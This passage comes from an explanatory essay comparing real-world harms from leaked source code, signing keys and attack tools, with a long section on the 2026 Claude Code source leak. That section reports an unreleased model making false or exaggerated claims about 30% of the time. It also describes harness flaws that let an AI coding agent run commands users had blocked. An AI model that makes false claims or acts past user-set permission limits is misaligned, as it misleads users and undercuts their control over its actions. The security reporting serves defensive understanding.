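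TechSpot's *Rockstar Games faces another leak* describes how much of the public interest was in what the files revealed about the game's cancelled expansions. Nobody appears to have publicly traced an attack on players' computers to the leak. Cheating continued, but it was already common before the leak. In September 2024 Rockstar added a new anti-cheat system to the PC version of GTA Online, the multiplayer part of the game. Some cheaters were still active the following February, according to Sportskeeda's *Cheat dev explains how they work post-GTA Online BattlEye anti-cheat integration*.

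The most serious attack on GTA Online players in this period came 11 months before the public leak. PC Gamer's *GTA Online patch aims to fix exploit that let hackers steal money* reported that in January 2023 attackers began stealing other players' in-game money, resetting their progress and corrupting their accounts. MITRE's *CVE-2023-24059* (2023), the official record of the flaw, confirms that attackers exploited it and says the flaw allowed "partial remote code execution" or changes to files on a player's PC. Players feared that someone would extend this to full control of their PCs.

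The exploit spread through paid "mod menus", programs that give cheaters extra powers, according to GamesRadar's *GTA Online update fixes exploit that let griefers corrupt player accounts*. Cheating and attacks on players therefore overlap somewhat, since cheat sellers already have customers who might use a more harmful exploit. Rockstar's patch the next month changed how players' computers exchange messages.

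This attack is a useful baseline because it shows that players of a large online game can suffer serious harm when its source is not public. It is an imperfect one because the thieves had taken the code from Rockstar four months earlier, and people had reportedly traded it privately before the public leak (DSOGaming, 2023). Nothing links the attackers to the stolen code, but they could have found the flaw either in that code or in the copy of the game that every player had.

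## The Claude Code leak of March 2026

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, a tool that lets programmers hand work to its Claude models. This was the current version of a popular and fast-growing product, whereas the leaked game code was mostly years old.

The models run on Anthropic's servers. The program on the user's computer, often called a harness, lets a model read and edit files and run commands, and determines when the user must give permission. A flaw in the harness could let an attacker run commands on a programmer's computer, which often holds passwords and keys for other systems.

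### A debugging file in the wrong package

Anthropic writes Claude Code in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. Developers don't usually turn such programs into machine instructions before shipping them. Instead, a tool called a bundler merges the source files and "minifies" the result, removing comments and spacing and shortening many of the names. The login check from the first section, rewritten in JavaScript, might ship like this:

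```
function t(e){return e.failedAttempts<5}
```

The comment and the function's name are gone, but minifiers usually keep the names of data fields, so a reader can still see that the number is a count of failed attempts. In the decompiled C version, an analyst had to work that out.

Minified code is hard to debug because an error message may give only a position in a very long line of text. A source map is a file that links each position to the original file and line. It can also contain the full text of the original files so that a debugger can display them. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* reports that the Claude Code map contained this text, about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Anyone with the map could extract the source without reverse engineering.

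Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The bundler used for Claude Code creates source maps by default, and nobody had configured npm to exclude the map from version 2.1.88. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain start-up, found the map and posted about it on X.

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed a manual step in the release process, according to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*. An early version of the tool had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

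### What readers gained

The leak did not include training data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic said it exposed no customer data or credentials either. In the terms used earlier, this was a leak of design knowledge with no embedded secrets. The code came from a product that anyone could download, so the leak is only an indirect test of a lab's internal defences.

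The leak added less to public knowledge of Claude Code's design than half a million lines of code would suggest. VentureBeat pointed out that people could already extract every piece of quoted text from the minified program, and that the readable source mainly saved them research effort. SpecterOps' *An Evening with Claude (Code)* (2025) describes how a researcher had already looked for flaws without the readable source, after expecting the tool to be open source. The researcher started from other people's accounts of vulnerabilities and a blog post about a source map in an early release, although the program had changed a great deal since that release.

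The source did contain some things that the minified program lacked, such as the programmers' comments. It also revealed information more useful to competitors than to attackers, including unfinished features that Anthropic had switched off in the public version. One of these was Kairos, an agent that would run constantly in the background. *Inside Claude Code* reports that the files also included an error rate for an unreleased model, which made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version.

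One of the exposed defences depended on secrecy. Trend Micro describes code that inserted fake tool definitions into Claude Code's traffic to spoil it for competitors who might train models on it. A competitor who knows about the fakes can try to filter them out, though nobody seems to have reported doing so.

### Copies and takedowns

Anthropic withdrew the package promptly, but copies were already spreading on GitHub, the main code-sharing site. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* reports that one reconstruction gained 50,000 stars, which work like bookmarks, in under two hours. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 forks, or linked copies.

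The same day, Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice under US copyright law. Ars Technica reported that the notice named one repository and nearly 100 of its forks, but GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories because Anthropic had alleged that all or most of the forks infringed its copyright to the same extent. Many of them contained no leaked code. The named repository belonged to a network of forks connected to Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which holds material the company had chosen to share. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz called the takedown an abuse of the law (quoted in PiunikaWeb, 2026).

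Anthropic then withdrew the notice for everything except the one repository and 96 forks, according to Analytics Insight. If the figure of 40,000 is roughly right, the final notice covered a tiny share of the copies. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* reports that two people had also used AI agents to recreate the program within a few hours and published the result.

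Anthropic's copyright claim may be weak. The research firm Gartner pointed out, as VentureBeat reported, that US copyright requires a human author and that Anthropic says AI wrote about 90% of Claude Code. Whether or not this was the reason, security companies were much more willing to study this code than researchers had been to study the Windows source in 2004. Two published findings under their own names within a week, so this leak's effect on the discovery of flaws is unusually easy to see.

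### Flaws that researchers found in the code

Two days after the leak, Adversa AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, published the first finding in *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026). Claude Code lets users block particular commands, but Adversa found that the tool did not enforce these blocks in some circumstances.

Adversa almost certainly used the leaked source, because SecurityWeek's account of the flaw quotes a programmer's comment from the code responsible, and minification would have removed that comment from the shipped program. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude Code leak*, the source also contained a newer check that enforced the bans correctly, but Anthropic had not enabled it in the public versions. The leaked code was a little like a flaw record, since anyone who compared the two checks could see what the older one missed.

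Anthropic appears to have fixed the problem in version 2.1.90, which must have been out by 3 April, when Phoenix Security tested its successor. Attackers who learned of the flaw from Adversa's post had perhaps a day before the fix arrived, and Claude Code normally updates itself. Internet Explorer 5 users, by contrast, had waited months for a patch for the bitmap flaw.

Outsiders could find flaws of this kind without the source. *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of the software company GitLab, describes a different way around the same bans. An outside researcher had reported it before the leak. The source probably helped Adversa find its flaw faster, but someone might well have found it anyway.

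Phoenix Security explicitly credits the leak for its discovery of three flaws. It began work on the evening of 31 March and reported them to Anthropic within hours. Its AI tools, some of which used Anthropic's models, produced more than 100 initial findings. It narrowed these to eight candidates and confirmed three. All three received CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for vulnerabilities, on 6 April.

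Anthropic did not accept that these were vulnerabilities, and on 29 May VulnCheck, the company that had assigned the CVE numbers, withdrew them. One finding was documented behaviour that Anthropic warned users about, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026). Another required an attacker who already had control equivalent to running code, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026). The third was in code that nobody could trigger in normal use, according to *CVE-2026-35021* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

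Phoenix had disputed Anthropic's view, and its tests do show that the program behaved as Phoenix described. They disagreed over whether a real attacker would gain anything from this behaviour. Twinkle had similar difficulty judging the suspicious lines it found in the Windows 2000 source.

### Counting the security advisories

Anthropic publishes security advisories for Claude Code on GitHub. If the leak had led to a wave of discoveries, the number should have risen after March. goard, a site that displays GitHub's data, lists 30 advisories from June 2025 to June 2026:

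| Month | Advisories |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 |
| July 2025 | 0 |
| August 2025 | 3 |
| September 2025 | 3 |
| October 2025 | 2 |
| November 2025 | 2 |
| December 2025 | 1 |
| January 2026 | 1 |
| February 2026 | 7 |
| March 2026 | 1 |
| **After the leak** | |
| April 2026 | 3 |
| May 2026 | 2 |
| June 2026 | 3 |

Anthropic published 21 advisories in the nine months from July 2025 to March 2026, or about seven every three months. It published eight in the three months after the leak, a difference that could easily be chance. The 21 include one undated advisory, whose position in the list puts it in August or September 2025.

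Most of those eight had nothing to do with the leak anyway. stack.watch's *Anthropic Claude Code* gives the version in which Anthropic fixed each of the April and May flaws:

| Published | Program | Fixed in version | Could the leak have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Claude Code | 2.1.75 | No, fixed before the leaked version |
| 20 April | Claude Code | 2.1.64 | No, fixed before the leaked version |
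| 24 April | Claude Code | 2.1.84 | No, fixed before the leaked version |
| 6 May (two flaws) | Claude Desktop | 1.3834.0 and 1.4304.0 | Unlikely, since this is a separate app |
| 13 June | Claude Code | Not known | Possibly |
| 25 June (two flaws) | Claude Code | 2.1.163 for one | Possibly |

That leaves three candidates. One of the flaws published on 25 June had been in the program since version 2.1.38, according to GitLab, so it was certainly in the leaked code. Anthropic thanks outside researchers for reporting both flaws published that day through HackerOne, a service that passes vulnerability reports to companies. It credited reporters the same way before the leak, for example in OSV's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026). The acknowledgements don't explain how the reporters found the flaws, so we can't tell from them whether anyone used the leaked source.

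The series also omits the discoveries most clearly connected with the leak. None of the 30 advisories matches Adversa's flaw, and Phoenix's three findings are absent because Anthropic did not regard them as vulnerabilities. At least one company used the leak to find a real flaw within two days, but the monthly count alone would suggest that the leak revealed almost nothing.

Publication dates are also a poor guide to discovery dates. The seven advisories of February 2026 came out on two days. One concerned a flaw that Anthropic had fixed in version 1.0.111, which was available by early October 2025, at least four months before the advisory. With a similar delay, an advisory for a flaw found in the leaked code in April 2026 might not appear until August or later.

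The product was also growing quickly, and more researchers were probably studying it. Both trends should increase the number of advisories even without a leak, so a rise after March would have been hard to attribute to the leak. The lack of a clear rise despite these trends is slightly more informative, and makes a large, immediate wave of discoveries unlikely. But a few extra flaws, or a slow increase over the following year, would not show up in three months of such small numbers.

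### Attacks on users

Nobody appears to have confirmed an attack on Claude Code users that relied on a flaw found in the leaked source. RadicalNotion.AI's *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* counts 34 CVE records for the tool and finds none in the KEV catalogue. This is weak reassurance, because the catalogue can't include an attack that nobody has noticed, and a programmer whose keys were stolen through a malicious project might never trace the theft to Claude Code.

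Attackers could also try older flaws. vuln.today's *Claude Code* lists exploit code as available for six flaws that were public before the leak. The exploits would work only on copies that had not been updated, but using them required no study of the source.

The attacks that followed the leak targeted people who wanted to see the code. By 1 April, criminals had set up GitHub repositories that offered the "leaked" source or a version with "unlocked enterprise features", according to Trend Micro. Some appeared near the top of Google results for searches such as "leaked Claude Code source". The download contained Vidar, which steals browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals route their internet traffic through the victim's computer.

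Trend Micro found 104 repositories that were created within a week of the leak and used related keywords. It confirmed that two of them distributed malware. That count may understate how many repositories the criminals used, because they worked from disposable accounts and opened new repositories when GitHub removed the old ones. Trend Micro did not report how many people were infected.

The leak gave these criminals little more than a topical new name for their malware. Trend Micro thinks the same group had probably been running the operation since February 2026, impersonating more than 25 software brands. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium warned in SecurityWeek that attackers might use the leaked code to build convincing imitations of Claude Code that secretly installed malware. These criminals instead distributed "ClaudeCode_x64.exe", which was functionally the same program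 they had been passing off as other software and pretended to be a graphics driver updater.

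## Leaked signing keys and passwords

The files that Lapsus$ published from Nvidia in early 2022 included the company's signing keys. Criminals could therefore put Nvidia's genuine digital signature on their malware, whereas those who used the Claude Code leak as bait could use only Anthropic's name.

### How code signing works

Code signing lets a computer check who made a program and whether anyone has changed it since. The main parts, which NIST's *Security Considerations for Code Signing* describes, work together like this:

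1. The developer creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone.
2. A certificate authority (CA), a company that the operating system trusts to check identities, confirms who the developer is. It then issues a certificate, a file that links the public key to the developer's name and has a start date and an expiry date.
3. When a program is ready, the developer's signing tool calculates a hash, a number that serves as a short fingerprint of the file. It uses the hash and the private key to calculate the signature, then attaches the signature and the certificate to the program.
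4. A timestamp authority can add its own signed record of when this happened.
5. The user's operating system calculates the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. It also checks that the certificate came from a trusted CA and is still good.

A simplified example with tiny numbers shows why the private key matters. Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the program's hash is 4. The developer multiplies seven 4s together to get 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the operating system multiplies three 16s together to get 4,096 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If someone alters the program, the hash changes and the check fails.

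In a typical real key, the first number has more than 600 digits, which makes it impractical to work out the private key from the public one. But a thief who has the private key can do the same calculation as the developer and produce an equally valid signature.

NIST (2018), the US standards agency, explains that a valid signature proves that nobody has modified the code and shows who controlled it when it was signed. If the private key leaks, the signature no longer shows who controlled the code, because a thief can use the key to sign malware. News reports usually call the leaked keys "certificates", but certificates are public, since every signed program includes one.

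A certificate expires on a date set in advance, but programs signed before then can stay valid. Microsoft's *Deprecation of Software Publisher Certificates, Commercial Release Certificates, and Commercial Test Certificates* confirms that a Windows driver keeps working if its timestamp is earlier than the expiry date. The CA can also revoke a certificate early by adding it to a public list, but a computer will continue to trust the certificate until it receives the updated list.

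### Why Nvidia's expired certificates still worked

A driver runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can do things ordinary programs can't, such as shutting down antivirus software. Windows therefore refuses by default to load a driver without a valid signature.

Microsoft (2016) tightened this rule for new installations of Windows 10. Computers with Secure Boot switched on would load new drivers only if Microsoft itself had signed them. Microsoft made an exception for drivers signed with a certificate from before 29 July 2015, so that existing hardware would keep working. OSR's *Driver Signing Windows 10* described this exception as giving driver developers "breathing room".

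One of the leaked Nvidia certificates was valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018, according to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware*. Both qualified for the exception, the second by two days.

The exception depended on the age of the certificate rather than the driver. Bill Demirkapi, a security researcher at Zoom, explained in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* that Windows accepted these older certificates without a timestamp, even after they had expired. Without one, Windows could not distinguish a driver Nvidia signed in 2013 from one a criminal signed in March 2022.

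Microsoft could have blocked the certificates through a Windows update, but Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* pointed out that this might also stop some old, legitimate Nvidia drivers from working. Administrators could set rules for which Nvidia drivers to allow, but this was too complicated for most home users.

### Malware with Nvidia's signature

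The first signed malware appeared one day after the leak, according to ThreatDown. The early samples included Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from a computer's memory, and programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency. ITPro also listed remote access trojans and Cobalt Strike beacons, which both let an attacker control a computer from elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reported that all the samples used the certificate that had expired in 2014.

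The security researcher Florian Roth wrote a detection rule that finds programs signed with the leaked certificate and compiled after 1 March 2022. MalwareBazaar, a public database of malware samples, records 45 sightings under this rule, the first on 7 March 2022 and the last on 19 March 2026.

The true number of signed files is probably higher, because the database contains only submitted samples and the rule excludes older malware that criminals signed after the leak without recompiling it. The figure also doesn't measure how often attacks happened. One file might have infected thousands of computers or none, and someone may have submitted it long after criminals stopped using it.

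The best-documented attacks came from the gang behind the Cuba ransomware, which has no known link to the country. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. From early May 2022, Unit 42 saw the gang use a driver signed with the leaked certificate to disable security software before encrypting files. A small program installed the driver, which checked the name of every running program against a list of security products and shut down any that matched.

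CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2022), a joint advisory with the FBI, repeated Unit 42's finding and reported that the gang had compromised 101 organisations and received $60 million in ransom payments by August 2022. These figures cover the gang's attacks in general, and nobody has said how many involved the signed driver, so they don't measure the harm caused by the Nvidia leak.

The gang had also previously exploited a flaw in a legitimate driver from the antivirus company Avast to disable security software. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* calls this technique "bring your own vulnerable driver" and describes it as easier than getting a malicious driver signed, because the attacker doesn't need to write a driver or obtain a key.

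Sophos later found 11 related versions of the gang's driver, with signatures from four sources:

| Signature | Versions | First uploaded to the malware-scanning site VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuhai Liancheng Technology | 2 | 27 July 2022 |
| Microsoft's hardware compatibility programme | 7 | 9 August 2022 |
| Nvidia | 1 | 20 September 2022 |
| Beijing JoinHope Image Technology | 1 | 24 September 2022 |

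Sophos concluded that the gang had moved from stolen certificates to more trusted ones, ending with Microsoft's own. The dates don't show that the revocation of Nvidia's certificate forced this change. The first version with Microsoft's signature was uploaded six weeks before the one signed with Nvidia's certificate, which Sophos describes as already revoked. Upload dates also don't reliably show when the gang made or used each version, and Unit 42 had seen an Nvidia-signed driver in attacks that began in May.

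The table shows that the gang could get signatures from several sources. The Nvidia leak gave it a convenient one, but revoking the leaked certificate could not have stopped the gang from signing drivers.

### Closing the loophole

In March 2026 Microsoft announced that Windows would stop trusting this whole class of older driver signatures by default. In *Advancing Windows driver security*, Waxman (2026) explained that the old programme had required driver makers to store their own private keys, which had led to "abuse and credential theft". Microsoft had closed the programme to new drivers in 2021, but Windows still trusted the certificates in some cases.

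The new policy arrived with the April 2026 update, four years after the Nvidia leak, and covers only recent versions of Windows 11 and Windows Server. It includes a list of reputable old drivers that Windows will still load. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* explains that each computer starts in a trial period, when Windows records unapproved drivers but doesn't block them. Windows 11 starts blocking them after 100 hours of use and three restarts, but if an unapproved driver loads during that time, the count goes back to zero. A computer that regularly uses such a driver may never leave the trial period.

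The industry has also made signing keys harder to steal. ND-ISAC (2024), which shares security information among US defence companies, describes new rules that push developers to keep private keys in special hardware. The hardware signs the programs a developer sends to it without releasing the key. An intruder who copied every file on the developer's network would not get the key, but one who could reach the hardware might be able to use it to sign something.

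### Passwords and keys in the Twitch and Samsung code

Source code can contain secrets other than signing keys, such as passwords. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding such secrets, scanned the leaked code from Twitch and Samsung.

GitGuardian's *Security threats from the Twitch leak* reported nearly 6,600 secrets in more than 1,100 of about 6,000 repositories. The secrets included 194 keys for Amazon's cloud service AWS, hundreds of database logins and four keys for the payment company Stripe. Twitch's assurance that no passwords had leaked presumably referred only to its users' passwords.

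GitGuardian's *Samsung and Nvidia are the latest companies to involuntarily go open source* counted 6,695 secrets in the Samsung code. About three-quarters were private keys of various kinds, and there were also 80 AWS keys and 62 access tokens for GitHub's business service. GitGuardian's *Analyzing the Samsung Hack* attributes the similarity of the two totals to coincidence.

GitGuardian scanned the Samsung code with more than 350 detectors, each of which looks for the typical format of one kind of secret. It left out the detectors for generic passwords and random-looking text because they often produce false alarms, so the scan may have missed many ordinary passwords, which have no standard format.

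Nobody outside the companies knows how many of these secrets still worked. GitGuardian normally checks by trying each one, but chose not to here because doing so might have confused the investigators. Some were very likely valid when the code leaked. In the Twitch code, for example, GitGuardian found an AWS key that a developer had added on the day of the breach, and a payment-service key labelled for real transactions.

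Many others were probably useless to an outsider. The Twitch count included old versions of the code, so some keys may have expired or been replaced years earlier. Others were only for testing. GitGuardian estimated that about 90% of the Samsung secrets were for internal systems, which an outsider might have no way to reach. Of the private keys, 744 were encrypted, so a thief would also need the password to unlock them.

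Both companies also had reason to replace their secrets as soon as they learned of the leaks. Nobody appears to have publicly traced a later break-in to a key from either set. The companies may have acted in time, but an intruder who logs in with a valid password can look like an employee, and only the company can see the login records.

GitGuardian considered both totals normal for companies of this size. It reported that a typical organisation with 400 developers has more than 1,000 secrets in its internal code. GitHub's *Understanding your organization's exposure to secret leaks* (2025) reports that GitHub detected more than 39 million leaked secrets on its site in 2024 alone, so criminals who want working passwords don't have to wait for a famous company's code to leak.

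### Android manufacturers' keys

On 30 November 2022 Google published a report by Łukasz Siewierski, a member of its Android security team, on malware signed with phone makers' keys. It listed ten "platform certificates", each with a malware sample signed with the matching private key. Schneier on Security's *Leaked Signing Keys Are Being Used to Sign Malware* (2022) named Samsung, LG and MediaTek as the biggest companies on the list.

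A phone maker uses its platform key to sign the core Android application, which has access to almost everything on the phone. Any other app signed with the same key can ask for the same level of access, according to Google's report, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Android Platform Certificates Compromised*. Rapid7's *Leaked Android Platform Certificates Create Risks for Users* (2022) adds that the phone grants this access without asking the user. The user still had to install the malicious app. The leaked keys could not sign updates to the whole operating system, because phone makers use separate keys for those.

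The known malware was unimpressive given how powerful the keys were. Rapid7's quick analysis found adware, which makes money by showing unwanted advertisements. SC Media's *Malware apps signed with Android platform certificates* also mentions programs that steal information or download other malware. Rapid7 suspected that the keys had been widely available, since government hackers would probably have used them more discreetly. Google said that none of the signed malware had reached its official app store (Cimpanu, 2022, *Samsung, MediaTek, and other Android platform certs were leaked*).

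Nobody has publicly explained how the keys got out. Samsung's source code had leaked eight months earlier, and GitGuardian warned then that it might contain signing keys, but nothing connects the two leaks. The keys from LG and MediaTek presumably came from somewhere else. In IT Brew's *Danger of leaked platform certificates raises questions about security for Android phones* (2023), Erick Galinkin of Rapid7 said the ten certificates might be the only ones leaked or "the tip of the iceberg".

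Google advised the companies to replace the keys and said they had promptly taken protective measures. But iPhone in Canada's *Samsung's Android App-Signing Security Key Leaks, Used to Sign Malware Apps* reported that manufacturers were still using the compromised keys, and that Samsung had released app updates with its old key that same day. Both accounts could be true, because a company can block known malware without replacing the key. Replacing the key is awkward because phones already in use check the maker's own apps for the old signature.

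### MSI's firmware keys

Some keys can't be replaced. In 2023, private keys belonging to MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, leaked along with its source code. They included keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks a computer's firmware, the software that runs before the operating system starts.

Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) explains how Boot Guard checks firmware. At the factory, the manufacturer permanently stores a hash of its public key in the computer's chipset by setting electronic fuses. When the computer starts, it uses this hash to confirm that the manufacturer's key is genuine. That key verifies a second key, which verifies the first part of the firmware. The private halves of both keys leaked, so an attacker could sign altered firmware that Boot Guard would accept.

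MSI can create a new key for future models. But computers it has already sold will accept only the old one, and their owners can't change the fuses. Binarly, a firmware security company, wrote that revoking such keys could take years or be "impossible by design", depending on the case.

The leak included Boot Guard keys for 166 MSI products and firmware update signing keys for 57. It also affected other manufacturers, because they sometimes share keys. Binarly found one leaked key, which can unlock powerful debugging functions, on devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller companies. Binarly thought this key might be left over from early versions of the hardware, in which case finished products should not accept it. Intel said it was aware of the reports and was investigating, according to ServeTheHome's *Intel Boot Guard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked* (2023).

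Binarly checked the firmware on MSI's website and concluded that nobody had inserted malicious code during the breach. No attack using the leaked keys seems to have become public. An attacker would need a way to write altered firmware to the victim's computer, and most criminals have easier options. Firmware attacks are also hard to detect, so the lack of reports is only mildly reassuring.

### How secrets differ from design knowledge

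| Leaked secret | What it lets a thief do | Known abuse | Can the owner cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia signing keys | Make malware look like Nvidia software | Malware within a day, and later ransomware attacks | Yes, but old drivers may stop working |
| Passwords and keys in Twitch and Samsung code | Log in to company systems and cloud services | None publicly traced | Yes, one at a time |
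| Android platform keys | Give a malicious app control of a phone | Adware and other malware | Yes, but slowly |
| MSI Boot Guard keys | Make altered firmware pass the start-up check | None publicly known | Not on computers already sold |

Criminals can use a leaked key or password much sooner than leaked design knowledge. After the 2004 Windows leak, a skilled reader needed about two days to find the bitmap flaw, and the first reported attack came three months later. Criminals signed existing malware with Nvidia's leaked keys within a day. They didn't need to read Nvidia's code or understand its products. The Cuba gang needed skill to write its driver, but not to sign it.

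Abuse of a signing key is also easier to trace to a leak than abuse of a flaw found in leaked code. Each signed file contains the certificate's serial number, which researchers can look up years later, while an attack that uses a flaw contains nothing to show that the flaw was found in leaked code. This may make signing keys look more dangerous than leaked code simply because the harm is easier to see. Abuse of passwords is harder to trace than abuse of signing keys because the evidence is in the owner's private records.

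The owner can usually cancel a leaked secret without changing the product, as Twitch did with its stream keys. A vendor can't undo what readers learn about how a program works, but it can fix the flaws they find one by one. Cancelling a secret can also be slow if many devices depend on it, as in the Nvidia and Android cases.

A key built into hardware has features of both a password and design knowledge. The MSI key is part of the computer's design, so its owner can't take it back after a leak, which violates Kerckhoffs's rule that keys must be changeable. But like a password, it is useful immediately, because anyone who holds it can sign firmware without first finding a flaw.

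Leaking a decryption key that a manufacturer stores in every device it sells would be less dangerous than leaking MSI's private keys. A skilled buyer could extract the decryption key from a single device, so a source code leak would only save other people the work. MSI's computers contain only the means to check a signature, so outsiders could not have obtained the private keys by reverse engineering them.

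## Leaked attack tools compared with leaked product code

Many attack tools can be used as soon as they leak, as Nvidia's signing keys could, and several leaks of such tools led to attacks that outsiders could measure. These cases suggest what public data would have shown if many criminals had found a use for the leaked Windows, Samsung or Nvidia code.

### Hacking Team's Flash exploits

Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. On 5 July 2015 an unknown hacker announced on Twitter that they had broken into its network, and began publishing its tools and messages. The files included two zero-days in Adobe Flash Player, then a very common browser add-on.

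Criminals at the time often used exploit kits, packages of exploits that a website tries on each visitor's browser. *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits* (Patricia, 2015), a post for the Finnish security company F-Secure, listed six kits that had adopted the first Flash exploit. F-Secure's detections of Flash exploits rose from 6 July, one day after the leak, until 9 July. They began to fall about two days after Adobe released a patch on 8 July. Detections soon rose again for Angler, one of the six kits, which had reportedly added an exploit for another Flash flaw that Adobe had not yet patched.

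Few leaks have left such a clear record of exploitation rising and then falling with the patch. The figures come from one company's customers, and they count attempted attacks, whether or not they succeeded. But SecurityWeek reported that criminals were using the exploit to install the Cryptowall ransomware, and Moran and Koehl (2015), in *The Italian Connection*, traced use of both Flash zero-days to several independent espionage groups.

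Attackers were exploiting the first flaw before the leak. According to SecurityWeek's *Hacking Team’s Flash Player Zero-Day Spotted in Attacks Prior to Breach*, Trend Micro found that someone, apparently with access to Hacking Team's products, had used it against people in Korea and Japan from late June. The leak extended the threat from a few chosen targets to anyone who visited a website hosting the exploit.

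### The NSA's Windows exploits

On 14 April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing and could take over a computer across a network without its user doing anything.

The Israeli security company Check Point saw the first large wave of attacks on 21 April, a week after the leak. Its *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that DoublePulsar, a tool from the same leak that gives an attacker continuing access to a computer, had infected more than 400,000 machines by early May. According to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*, the security company Proofpoint found that attackers had used EternalBlue since April to mine the cryptocurrency Monero on other people's computers, and thought this operation might be larger than the WannaCry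 attack.

That later attack was WannaCry, ransomware that spread from computer to computer by itself. It appeared on 12 May, four weeks after the leak. Fortune (2017) reported that the antivirus company Avast counted more than 57,000 infections in 99 countries on the first day, and that hospitals in parts of England had to turn patients away. *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (Fortune, 2017) reports that it had reached at least 150 countries by the following Monday. On 27 June, a destructive program called NotPetya used EternalBlue as one of its ways to spread.

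Microsoft had patched the flaw on 14 March, a month before the leak, in every version of Windows it still supported. Russo infers that the NSA's hackers warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. WannaCry's victims were mostly organisations that had not installed the two-month-old patch or ran versions of Windows too old to receive it. Slow patching deserves part of the blame, along with the Shadow Brokers and the NSA, which had kept the flaw to itself until it lost control of the exploit.

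The sequence also helps separate the effect of knowing about a flaw from the effect of having a working tool. Russo notes that the March patch effectively disclosed the flaw to anyone who could compare the old and new versions of Windows. Attackers had a month to do this before the Shadow Brokers published a finished exploit, but the first large wave of attacks came a week after the leak. Some attackers might eventually have built their own exploit, so the leak may partly have brought forward attacks that would have happened anyway.

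### The Mirai source code

Mirai was a program that took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying common factory-set passwords. Whoever controlled it could order the devices, together called a botnet, to flood a website with traffic until the site stopped working. On 30 September 2016, Mirai's author posted the source code on a hacking forum.

Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, tracked the botnet for seven months, partly by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses for the distinctive signals that infected devices sent to find new victims. Before its code was released, Mirai already had between 200,000 and 300,000 devices in September and had hit the security journalist Brian Krebs's website with one of the largest floods of traffic on record.

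By mid-October, about two weeks after the release, newer botnets run by other operators had overtaken the original. On 21 October one of them attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and disrupted access to sites including Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. The researchers identified 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with each other. They could not prove that each group had a different operator, but some of the groups attacked one another, which suggests that many did.

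The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from samples people uploaded to the malware-scanning site VirusTotal. The researchers found 24 distinct Mirai programs from the eight weeks before the release and 570 from the four months after it, up to the end of January, which is roughly ten times the earlier rate. Part of the increase may reflect greater interest in Mirai after the attacks on Krebs and Dyn. The researchers also counted 15,194 attacks by late February, but they began monitoring attack commands only three days before the release, so this total has no useful baseline.

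The number of infected devices peaked at 600,000 in late November, after someone added an exploit for a flaw in home routers, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February. The operators were competing for a limited supply of badly protected devices, and Mirai removed rival programs from any device it infected. Publishing the code gave many more people a botnet without permanently increasing the number of infected devices.

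Success did not depend on improving the code, either. The botnet that attacked Dyn was the largest by the researchers' rough measure of size, yet its samples showed no sign of development over time. Another botnet, whose operator kept adding new passwords, ranked only 19th of the 33.

### The Babuk source code

In September 2021 one of the people behind the Babuk ransomware leaked its source code. The most useful part was a version for ESXi, VMware software that lets one physical server do the work of many. Criminals who encrypt an ESXi server can disable a large part of a company's systems at once.

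In December 2021, about three months after the leak, the security company SentinelOne linked a new ransomware called Rook to the Babuk code. Trend Micro found another, Cheerscrypt, in several attacks on ESXi servers around May 2022. SentinelOne later counted nine ransomware families for ESXi built on Babuk, all of which emerged between mid-2022 and mid-2023, according to Global Security Mag's *Hypervisor ransomware*. The Record puts the number at ten. SentinelOne thought the code let criminals attack Linux-based systems even if they lacked the expertise to write a working program themselves.

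The number of ransomware families is a poor guide to the number of victims. SentinelOne's *Hypervisor Ransomware* also found overlaps with programs attributed to Conti and REvil, established gangs that would presumably have kept attacking companies without Babuk's code. The leak also helped defenders. SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware* reports that researchers used it to release a free decryption tool for Babuk's victims about two months later.

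### DarkSword and the iPhone attacks of 2026

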